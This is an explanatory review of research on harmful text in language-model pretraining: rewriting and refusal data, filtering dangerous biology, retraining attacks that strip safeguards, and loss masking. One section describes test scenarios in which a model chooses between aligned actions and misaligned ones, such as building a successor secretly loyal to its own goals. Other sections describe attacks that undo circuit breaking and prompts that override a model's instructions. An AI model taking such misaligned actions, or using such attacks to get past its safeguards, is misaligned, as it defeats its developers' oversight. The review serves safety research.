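The rewritten material came from somewhat harmful pages, which the safety classifier had rated 1 to 3. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote each one to keep the facts and explain what was dangerous or wrong. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture shows and why people did such things. The refusal dialogues were made from the worst pages, rated 4 or 5. For moral education, the same model turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request.

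The paper takes the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% as a sign that a model never trained on unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is a reasonable reading, but the raw web text is the only one of the five datasets that deliberately includes the original harmful pages, and the three best results all came from data that replaced those pages with rewritten text or refusals. If models needed the original text, the models trained on the replacements should have done worse than the one trained on raw text, but they did better.

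The table also doesn't establish that knowledge of harm is what helped. Refusal dialogues in pretraining are extra refusal practice, and moral education isn't very different. Together they account for 13.6 points of the improvement. Rewriting accounts for about 10 points over the safest pages alone, and this is the better evidence that a model benefits from knowing about harmful subjects. (Adding warning markers to harmful passages brought the rate down further, to about 8%.)

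The rates in the table were also measured after the maths fine-tuning. Before it, a model pretrained on ordinary data and one pretrained with the safety data both gave harmful answers to almost no requests. Both could learn to refuse from ordinary safety tuning, but they differed in how well the refusals lasted through the maths fine-tuning. This still matters because developers and their customers often fine-tune models further, but it is a narrower claim than proponents of the view usually make.

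In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model will encounter unsafe text in conversations and documents after release, and that it won't learn to steer away from such text if pretraining removes all of it. They therefore rewrite only part of each page, keeping an unsafe opening and training the model to continue it safely. At each step, a stronger model can supply a safe continuation, and a judge compares candidate continuations, including the trained model's own, and rewards the best.

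A Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters began with an average score of 76.9 on five safety tests. Further training on a cleaner dataset left it at 77.0, ordinary training on unsafe pages lowered it to 75.5, and the new method raised it to 91.1. But the model trained on cleaner data only predicted the next word, and didn't have a judge or write its own candidates. The gain could therefore have come from the unsafe openings or from a much better training signal. An experiment with the same judge and only safe openings would be the natural way to separate the two effects.

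### When to introduce the material

If a model does benefit from learning about harm, it may matter when in pretraining this happens. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), who include several of the researchers behind *Safety Pretraining*, used the same rewritten pages and refusals. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced this material. One model had it from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%, while a fourth was trained only on safe pages.

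With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started training on harmful material after 20% or 60% of training, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe pages. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at about 20% gave the best results. Starting at the beginning was best when the developers also used the warning markers to guide the model's output. So a model doesn't seem to need this material from the start of training, and may do slightly better if it learns general language first.

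Models that start later also read less of the material, which confounds timing with quantity. The paper responds that the effects don't rise or fall steadily with quantity, since models that read a middling amount were often the safest. Quantity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it still could if both too much and too little of this material make a model less safe.

The paper also reports scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The safe-only model answered 6.0% of questions correctly, while the model trained with rewritten material from the start answered 12.7%. Removing harmful pages, or failing to replace them, seems to have reduced the safe-only model's general knowledge considerably, which may help explain why it does badly. *Safety Pretraining* also warns that training on safe pages alone risks losing factual coverage. But the model that started on the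 rewritten material after 60% of training scored only 5.8% and was still among the safest base models, so lost knowledge can't be the whole explanation either.

The other result is a problem for the argument about recognition. Sam and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to separate safe pages from unsafe ones. The classifiers worked best for the models that had the safety material from the start, but those models weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. If better recognition led directly to safer behaviour, they should have been. Perhaps recognition matters only up to a point, or perhaps the classifiers measure something that the models don't use when answering.

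### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels about machines that turn on their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was extra documents, written by other models, about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In these documents, the AI either did what its developers would want ("aligned") or didn't ("misaligned").

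Each test question offered two possible actions. One question asks the model to design its successor, either with the goals the developers specified or with a secret loyalty to the model's own goals. Random guessing would give a misaligned answer 50% of the time. The table shows results for questions that had matching documents, first for the base models and then after fine-tuning and preference training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

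| Pretraining data | Base model | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 34% |
| Ordinary text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in the last tenth only | 67% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents in the last 1% only | 74% | 43% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Aligned documents in the last 1% only | 1% | 9% |

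The third row resembles Li and colleagues' result on toxicity. Training on documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made the base model slightly worse, but after later training it took the misaligned action less often than a model pretrained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure may make the behaviour easier for later training to target. When the misaligned documents came only near the end of pretraining, later training didn't undo the damage. The model trained on them throughout also saw them near the end, and saw about eleven times as many in total, so the early documents seem to have protected it somehow.

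This pattern rests on one training run for each kind of data. The misalignment rate of the model trained on misaligned documents also dropped early in the last tenth of pretraining, although the proportion of those documents had not changed, and Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop. A developer would need much better evidence before adding such documents on purpose.

The aligned documents had much larger effects. Many of them describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it, so the model does read about the bad option, but in a context that rejects it. *Safety Pretraining* did something similar with refusals and moral education. But the model didn't also need ordinary discussion of dangerous AI. When Tice and colleagues filtered this out and added aligned documents, the rate after later training was 7%, slightly lower than the 9% with aligned documents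 alone. Filtering alone lowered the rate from 45% to 31% in the base model and from 34% to 28% after later training, whereas removing the harmful pages in *Safety Pretraining* made that model worse.

These questions test which of two actions a model picks by letter, which is very different from testing whether it refuses a request for malware. The base rate of 45% is also close to chance, so the ordinary model may have had few settled tendencies of any kind.

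### Explaining what is wrong with a harmful answer

In the work described so far, the harmful material came in pretraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in fine-tuning. In *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, they trained Alpaca-7B, a model with no safety training, to explain what was wrong with its own harmful answers.

Researchers first got a language model to write harmful answers to about 10,000 harmful requests, mainly by adding words such as "harmful" and "unethical" to the instructions. Then they told the model that each answer might be harmful and asked it to explain why. Finally, they trained it to write these explanations with only the request and the harmful answer as input, and no hint that anything was wrong. They mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and safe answers.

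In a test on 1,523 harmful requests, the original model gave harmless answers 52.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on safe answers alone raised this to 63.0%, and adding the explanations raised it to 72.4%. Helpfulness scores on ordinary requests rose slightly. The final model still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the harmful requests, which is not safe by current standards, but it was substantially better than the model trained on safe answers alone.

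The paper justifies the method with Bayes' rule. For a request $X$, an answer $Y$ and a label $T$ that is either "harmful" or "harmless",

$$p(Y \mid X,T) = \frac{p(T \mid X,Y)\,p(Y \mid X)}{p(T \mid X)}.$$

Training on explanations improves $p(T \mid X,Y)$, the model's judgement of whether an answer is harmful. By Bayes' rule, if $p(Y \mid X)$ and $p(T \mid X)$ stay about the same, the model should also get better at $p(Y \mid X,T)$, which is writing the kind of answer it was asked for. This is why the method also reminds the trained model to be harmless when it answers.

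The derivation is suggestive at best. It assumes that the label doesn't depend on the request, but requests for help with a crime draw more harmful answers than requests for a recipe. It also assumes that the model's judging and writing are parts of one consistent probability distribution. Nothing in training forces them to be consistent, so a model can be very good at recognizing harmful answers and still write them.

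One of the control experiments provides a better argument for the method. When the researchers did not tell the model that an answer might be harmful, it gave worse explanations of what was wrong with the answer. A model trained on those explanations gave harmless answers only 63.3% of the time, practically the same as one fine-tuned on safe answers alone, even though it was shown the same harmful answers as the successful model. A rival method that trains on good and bad answers together with feedback reached 65.7%. So in this experiment, exposure to harmful answers did almost nothing by itself, and the benefit came from good explanations.

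The researchers also tested the method on ChatGLM-6B, which already had safety training, using attack prompts that instruct the model to ignore a first instruction and follow a harmful second one. After training with the method, the model gave harmless responses to 85.3% of these prompts, compared with 77.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. With only 136 prompts, the difference is about 11 responses. Both models date from 2023, and developers now use far more capable ones, which presumably need less help to identify what is wrong with an answer. Tan and colleagues propose a related method in which a model writes a critique and a verdict after each of its answers, though its main purpose is to improve reasoning.

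### Whether a model can refuse what it has never seen

An obvious weakness of the experiments on toxic text is that toxicity is mostly a matter of tone and attitude. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that filtering may work well against dangerous scientific knowledge even if it fails against toxicity. Even for harms similar to toxicity, results differ between kinds of model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that training image generators on more unsafe images consistently increased unsafe output, but only when the prompts were adversarial. Later training reduced the advantage of models trained on fewer unsafe images. These findings fit the unsteered results from Li and colleagues, but they do not show that unsafe images make an image model easier to control.

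Another reason for doubt is that the language models in these experiments are small. None has more than about 7 billion parameters, and most have between 1 and 2 billion. The entanglement argument depends on a shortage of dimensions, and larger models have more of them, so they might form a clear representation of a rare concept from less data. Large models are also trained on far more text. In the 10% condition, Li and colleagues used roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text, which would be about 0.02% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. If the absolute amount matters more than the share, a filter that missed a small fraction of toxic pages could easily leave enough behind. A developer filtering a dataset that large might never get close to the completely clean data on which the small models did badly.

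*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the argument about recognition. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. If a model had to know a subject to refuse it, the filtered models would have done badly at this task, but they didn't.

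After refusal training, one filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Its filter had replaced individual medical words with a blank marker and kept the rest of each page. A model whose filter had removed whole documents did much worse, and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. So how a developer filters may matter as much as whether they do.

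Rathi and Radford argue that the first model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It had almost never been trained on words like "catheter", so a question full of them stood out. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words that appeared thousands of times in harmless training sentences. So they argue that their result is compatible with the earlier findings about toxic text.

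Filtering also has a drawback. Simple classifiers on the filtered models' activations could distinguish medical text from other text almost as well as they could in the unfiltered model, but they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model like this can learn to refuse a whole subject, but a developer would probably have trouble teaching it to answer a nurse's question about an infection and refuse a question about spreading one.

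## The view that dangerous material should be left out

Supporters of filtering would rather keep dangerous material out of the training data, because refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. They argue that if a model was never trained on a method for making a virus spread more easily, no jailbreak can extract that method, and an attacker who removes the refusals gains nothing.

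The argument matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them and their developers can't recall the copies. According to *Deep Ignorance*, retraining consistently undoes the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, and it takes no more than several hundred updates to the model's weights. Developers who keep their weights private also have some reason to filter, because jailbreaks sometimes succeed and someone could steal the weights.

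All of this applies to dangerous knowledge much better than to insults, which take no precise facts to write.

### Building a filter

The most thorough public experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their data. They aimed to remove the kind of biology covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of 1,273 questions. The test covers facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to ones that someone making a biological weapon would need. It comes with 24,453 papers containing such facts and 66,360 papers on general biology.

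The filter first checks each document against a list of keywords. To build the list, the team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out specialised terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers and then check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if the sensitive papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive.

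A classifier can then review the flagged documents and restore those it judges harmless. The team trained a small model, ModernBERT-Large, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all of the original examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same facts in other forms. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 out of 1. The team set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping sensitive ones.

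Training had two phases: 500 billion tokens of web pages, then 50 billion tokens that included more science and examples of instructions. The "strong" filter used only the keyword list and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. The "weak" filter was the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, which reduced removals there to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text again, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Building and using the filter added only 0.83% to the computation, even with the classifier running in both phases.

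### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models all got right from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options. The model computes a probability for each answer separately, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

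| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points and the filtered models by 9 or 10, so the filtered models kept roughly half of the advantage. General biology knowledge probably accounts for some of what they kept, and clues in the options for some of the rest. Unfamiliarity with exam questions doesn't explain why the filtered models scored lower, because practice on nearly 100,000 such questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by the same 2 points.

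Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. But even the unfiltered model didn't have much dangerous knowledge. It scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similarly sized model trained on far more text, scored 72%.

### Retraining a filtered model

The team then attacked the models by training them on the sensitive papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. The team had also protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. After a little retraining, that model's score returned to the level of the unprotected model. It lost its protection even when the retraining used ordinary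 Wikipedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

One attack did work on the filtered models, by directly altering their internal activations. It raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the answer options were hidden. The team suspects that it mainly taught the models how to answer multiple-choice questions.

Lasting 10,000 steps is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but it isn't much of an obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the model's training data. A better argument for leaving the material out is that an attacker has to find the right text. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous papers could be harder to assemble. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the team claims resistance to tampering but not robustness, and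 expects that enough good data would restore the knowledge.

Other experiments suggest that restoring filtered knowledge can take much less training data. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's next-token loss on medical text. When pretraining also included steps that actively suppressed medical knowledge, the figure rose to 2.09 million. Loss may be easier to restore than exam scores, because a model can lower it by learning a subject's vocabulary and style without learning many facts.

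Filtering's advantage over other safeguards also varies. Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical words meant that regaining the knowledge took 13 times as much training as it did after unlearning. Removing whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, meant it took only 1.5 times as much. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information may not be the only reason the *Deep Ignorance* models were slow to relearn.

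Filtering is a common safeguard for models that work with biological sequences instead of language. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on a family of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, mostly those of viruses that infect humans, and had little effect on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the removed families restored the lost performance, and the computing time cost about $80 even for the largest models. An attacker would need the relevant sequences, but filtering seems to offer little protection for this kind of model.

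### What filtering did not prevent

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of sensitive papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking did better than filtering because it disrupts the model's use of the subject wherever the facts come from, and combining the two gave better coverage than either alone. However, no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

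Besides filtering, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the sensitive papers in two ways. One version was full of errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, such as calling the anthrax bacterium cone-shaped. The other replaced the important content with garbled high-school cell biology. They mixed these papers into the second phase of training, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain. The models did relearn a little more slowly on multiple choice, but otherwise the false papers worked no better than filtering alone, and they often raised scores on the biology test.

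False papers shouldn't be able to teach true facts. The team guesses that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions, and that rewriting each paper separately gave the models no consistent set of false beliefs to learn. The failure may therefore be partly due to weak tests. It also suggests that text about a dangerous subject can make a model better at answering questions on it even when the details are wrong.

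### What frontier developers have disclosed

By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* found that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2025) that such companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

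OpenAI says it used filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released that month. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), also from OpenAI, adds that the company cut several biology datasets by about half. Neither account states how much the filtering reduced the models' knowledge.

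In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and pretrained a "medium"-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. The paper calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the score above the 25% expected from guessing. By that measure, two-thirds of the harmful knowledge remained. The unfiltered model also had very little of this knowledge to begin with, and the experiment didn't include retraining.

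Not every developer filters for dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexually explicit content and personal data from a new model's pretraining text, but leaves filters aimed at individual harms for later.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. The alternative is to train on the dangerous material but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for this, which controls which weights each piece of training data can change.

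Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of the method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved a small set of weights for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. For some of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The whole network trained as usual on the remaining articles, including any biology the labels had missed. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

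The main advantage of this method over filtering is that it tolerates missed labels. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Once training on the labelled stories has stored Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those same weights.

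Restoring the Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of retraining. A model whose filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took the same amount, and a model that had undergone unlearning took 13 million. These figures are far higher than the one in *DETER*, and it isn't clear why, since both studies measured loss. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, so its overhead is considerably larger than that of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

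Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own small module, which the developer can switch on or off for different users. To measure how well a model $M$ knows a subject with test data $D$, they compare it with an ordinary model $M_0$ trained on everything:

$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell(M,D))}{L^{-1}(\ell(M_0,D))}.$$

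Here $\ell$ is the loss on the test data, and $L^{-1}$ converts a loss into the number of training steps at which the ordinary model reached it. A ratio of 1 means $M$ does as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

In a small test on children's stories, a topic with its module on had a ratio of 0.99, and one with its module off had 0.61. Filtering gave 0.99 for topics kept in the data and 0.65 for topics filtered out. Removed topics stay well above zero because a model that can write stories can partly write them on topics it has never seen. A larger test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run matched five separately filtered models with a fifth of the compute. When the sensitive data was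 only partly labelled, the modules removed the subjects far better than filtering did.

The separation isn't complete, because the shared part of that network also learned from about half of the sensitive batches. An attacker who steals the full model also gets the modules, so this approach loses some of the protection that filtering offers. A developer could release only the version without the modules.

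Confining knowledge is harder once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge in a finished model into new components and then deletes them. The deletion leaves a substantial amount of the knowledge behind, and a separate clean-up step has to remove the rest.

### Objections to leaving material out

The most common objection is that dangerous biology is mostly ordinary biology used to do harm. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", and more than half of what it flagged in testing was harmless. A filter narrow enough to keep medical research in the training data may leave a capable model with most of what an attacker needs, and Anthropic's modest result is consistent with that. A broad filter could make the model much less useful to scientists.

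Supporters can reply that the measured losses are small. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on chemistry and biology exam questions at their chosen threshold, though stricter filtering hurt these subjects most. Rathi and Radford found that removing individual words instead of whole documents preserved more general biology knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge. But exam scores are weak evidence of whether a working virologist would miss the removed material. Removable modules are a better answer for that user, as is a suggestion in *Deep Ignorance* to give trusted users a database of sensitive papers, which a filtered model can still read.

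Filters also make mistakes, and a model may not need much text to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. A filter's performance on a test set may not predict how well it works in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that did best on generated test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. But when it was used as a second check on real web pages, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filtering at all.

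A developer can compensate by removing more. The summary of *Deep Ignorance* concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, because removing about a tenth of the training data did so little damage. This is reasonable for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, but less certain for one meant to help with advanced research.

In the available measurements, filtering works better as models grow, although larger models might be able to work out missing facts from what they do know. A model with 1.8 billion parameters and word-level filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and the gap grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. But these models are tiny by current standards, and most of the measurements are of loss. Shilov and colleagues also point to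 evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If so, a filter that misses a fixed share of documents would offer less protection on a larger dataset.

Search tools are a more serious problem for filtering. The experiment with abstracts suggests that a filtered model with access to the right papers would be almost as helpful as an unfiltered one. *Deep Ignorance* replies that the user could search directly, so the model adds little. That is true when the user needs to look up a fact, but less true when an agent can find twenty papers, compare their methods and explain why an experiment failed. A company that hosts its model can at least monitor or restrict its searches. With an open-weight model, filtering protects best against people who don't know which papers to supply.

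Finally, a developer needs dangerous examples to build the filter. The *Deep Ignorance* team used thousands of expert-chosen papers. Chen and colleagues lacked labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmful questions about weapons. A developer who filters therefore still has to collect disallowed outputs, and may even produce new ones, but the classifier learns from them instead of the main model, and the developer never has to release the classifier. The documents the filter rejects are also sensitive, because they are a ready-made collection for anyone who wants to retrain a model. The *Deep Ignorance* team chose not to publish theirs.

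## The view that a model can read harmful text without learning to write it

Filtering harmful text out of the training data stops a model from learning to write it, but also removes examples that could have taught the model to recognise harm. Some researchers think a developer can avoid this trade-off. A language model could perhaps learn to recognise insults or bomb recipes without learning to write them, just as a bank clerk learns to spot forged notes without learning to print them.

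The technical basis for this view is that a model learns both to predict each word in a training text and to use that word to predict later ones. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls these the word's target role and context role. Ordinary training always combines the two, but a developer can separate them. If harmful words are used only as context, the model can still learn what tends to follow them without being directly trained to write them.

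How well a model can learn to recognize harmful text without learning to write it probably depends on how precisely it has to classify the text. It needs very little chemistry to tell that a page is about nerve agents, but telling a working recipe from a broken one takes most of the chemistry needed to write one.

### Taking harmful words out of the loss

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a form of pretraining called SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier gives each word $x_i$ a label $l_i$, which is 1 if the word is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. Training then minimises

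$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i}\left[\mathbb{1}_{[l_i=0]}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \mathbb{1}_{[l_i=1]}\,f(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ switches each term on or off according to the label, so low-risk words count in the usual way. High-risk words are treated in one of two ways. The masked version sets $f$ to zero, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The penalty version sets $f$ to $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the high-risk word, so the loss rises as the model becomes more likely to write it.

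Suppose only "scum" is labelled high-risk in the sentence "He called her scum, so she blocked him", and the model gives it a probability of 0.02 after "He called her". The last column below shows how hard training pushes on the model's score for the word, in the same units as the earlier "Sure" and "Sorry" example.

| Training | Loss on "scum" | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.91 | +0.98 |
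| Masked | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The penalty is tiny because the model was already unlikely to write the word. If the word's probability were 0.9, the loss would be 2.30 and the push would be −0.9.

In all three cases the model also has to predict "blocked". If it gives that word a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00. To lower the loss, it has to register that "scum" is an insult, because "blocked" would be a poor guess after "He called her brilliant". Training on "blocked" therefore changes how the model processes "scum", which is how it is supposed to learn to recognize harmful text.

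Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered its data for toxicity, so it had trained on little toxic text. For the last 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the researchers swapped in 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed the filter. The classifier scored whole sentences, and put 34 million tokens in definitely toxic sentences, 81 million in possibly toxic ones and 97 million in harmless ones. The masked version left both toxic groups out of the loss. The penalty version penalised only the definitely toxic group, because penalising the possibly toxic sentences slightly damaged the model.

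The researchers had the models continue 2,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which Li and colleagues also used, and scored the continuations automatically for toxicity. To measure recognition, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

The model trained in the ordinary way on all the Reddit text wrote the most toxic text. Models trained with either version of SLUNG wrote significantly less, and their probes recognised toxicity better, even though the ordinary model had been trained to predict every toxic word. The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text and was the worst at recognising it. SLUNG's advantages lasted through a round of instruction tuning.

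Wang and colleagues also trained one model on only the harmless Reddit sentences, and its recognition of toxicity did not improve. Li and colleagues' work with 4chan text had no such comparison, so any informal writing might have helped there. Wang and colleagues' result suggests that the toxic text itself matters, at least for recognising toxicity. The comparison isn't perfect, because this model was trained on less than half as much Reddit text, with sentences missing.

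The penalty made the model less fluent on Reddit text than the other two versions. Perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better) on new, harmless Reddit text was 17.14 for the masked version, 17.19 for the model trained on harmless sentences and 17.91 for the penalty version. All three did better than the original OLMo, which scored 18.78. On ordinary pretraining text, the three versions were practically the same. The penalty seems to have pushed the model away from how Reddit users write in general, including when they are polite.

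In shorter runs, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 to 320 million tokens. The masked version kept getting better at recognition as the amount grew, and it benefited more from large amounts than the penalty version did. Its writing also became somewhat more toxic, though much less than with ordinary training, so masking doesn't completely separate reading from writing. The increase could come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed, or from the model using some of the same weights to read and write.

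A second test shows more clearly what masking covers. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about invented authors, treating the authors' names as the high-risk words, and then asked the model about those authors.

| Model | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
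| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The original model mostly copied names from the questions. The masked model rarely did, and it still learned many of the facts. This is a good result if the aim is to suppress names. For dangerous material it is also a warning, because the model learned to write everything the mask didn't cover. If a classifier flags the name of a poison but misses the temperature in the next sentence, training will teach the model to write the temperature.

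### What a model learns from masked text

Wang and colleagues did not try to jailbreak their models or retrain them to write toxic text, so their results don't show how much a model learns from text it only reads. Results from other studies are mixed.

Models seem to learn little of the exact wording of text they read but aren't trained to write. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that extracts the requests a developer used in fine-tuning. The attack stopped working when the developer had masked the requests in the training loss.

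Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied a related case at OpenAI. They fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, and trained them to end some of these emails with a secret four-digit code. When the masked input also contained the code, models learned to copy it but could barely recall it once the researchers removed it from the input, even after many repetitions in training. When the code was not visible in the input and the model had to supply it from the surrounding details, recall could become reliable.

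This is reassuring when a refusal quotes part of a masked harmful answer, since the model can copy the quotation. It is less reassuring when a harmless-looking sentence after harmful text adds a new detail, because the model can't copy that detail, so training pushes the model to memorise it.

Exact recall is also narrower than knowledge. Rathi and Radford tested something closer to knowledge when they compared masking medical words in text with replacing them with a blank marker. Models of both kinds scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so reading the masked words as context taught models little they could use in an exam.

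Relearning was another matter. The masked model needed only 3 times as much retraining as a model that had undergone unlearning, compared with 13 times for the model with blanked-out words, so it relearned medicine with about a quarter of the text. Reading does seem to make writing easier to train later. (Masking still did better than removing whole documents.)

After refusal training, the masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, whereas blanking the words out had improved refusals. In this experiment, letting the model read the words was worse than hiding them on both counts, though a task that requires finer distinctions might favour a model that had read the text.

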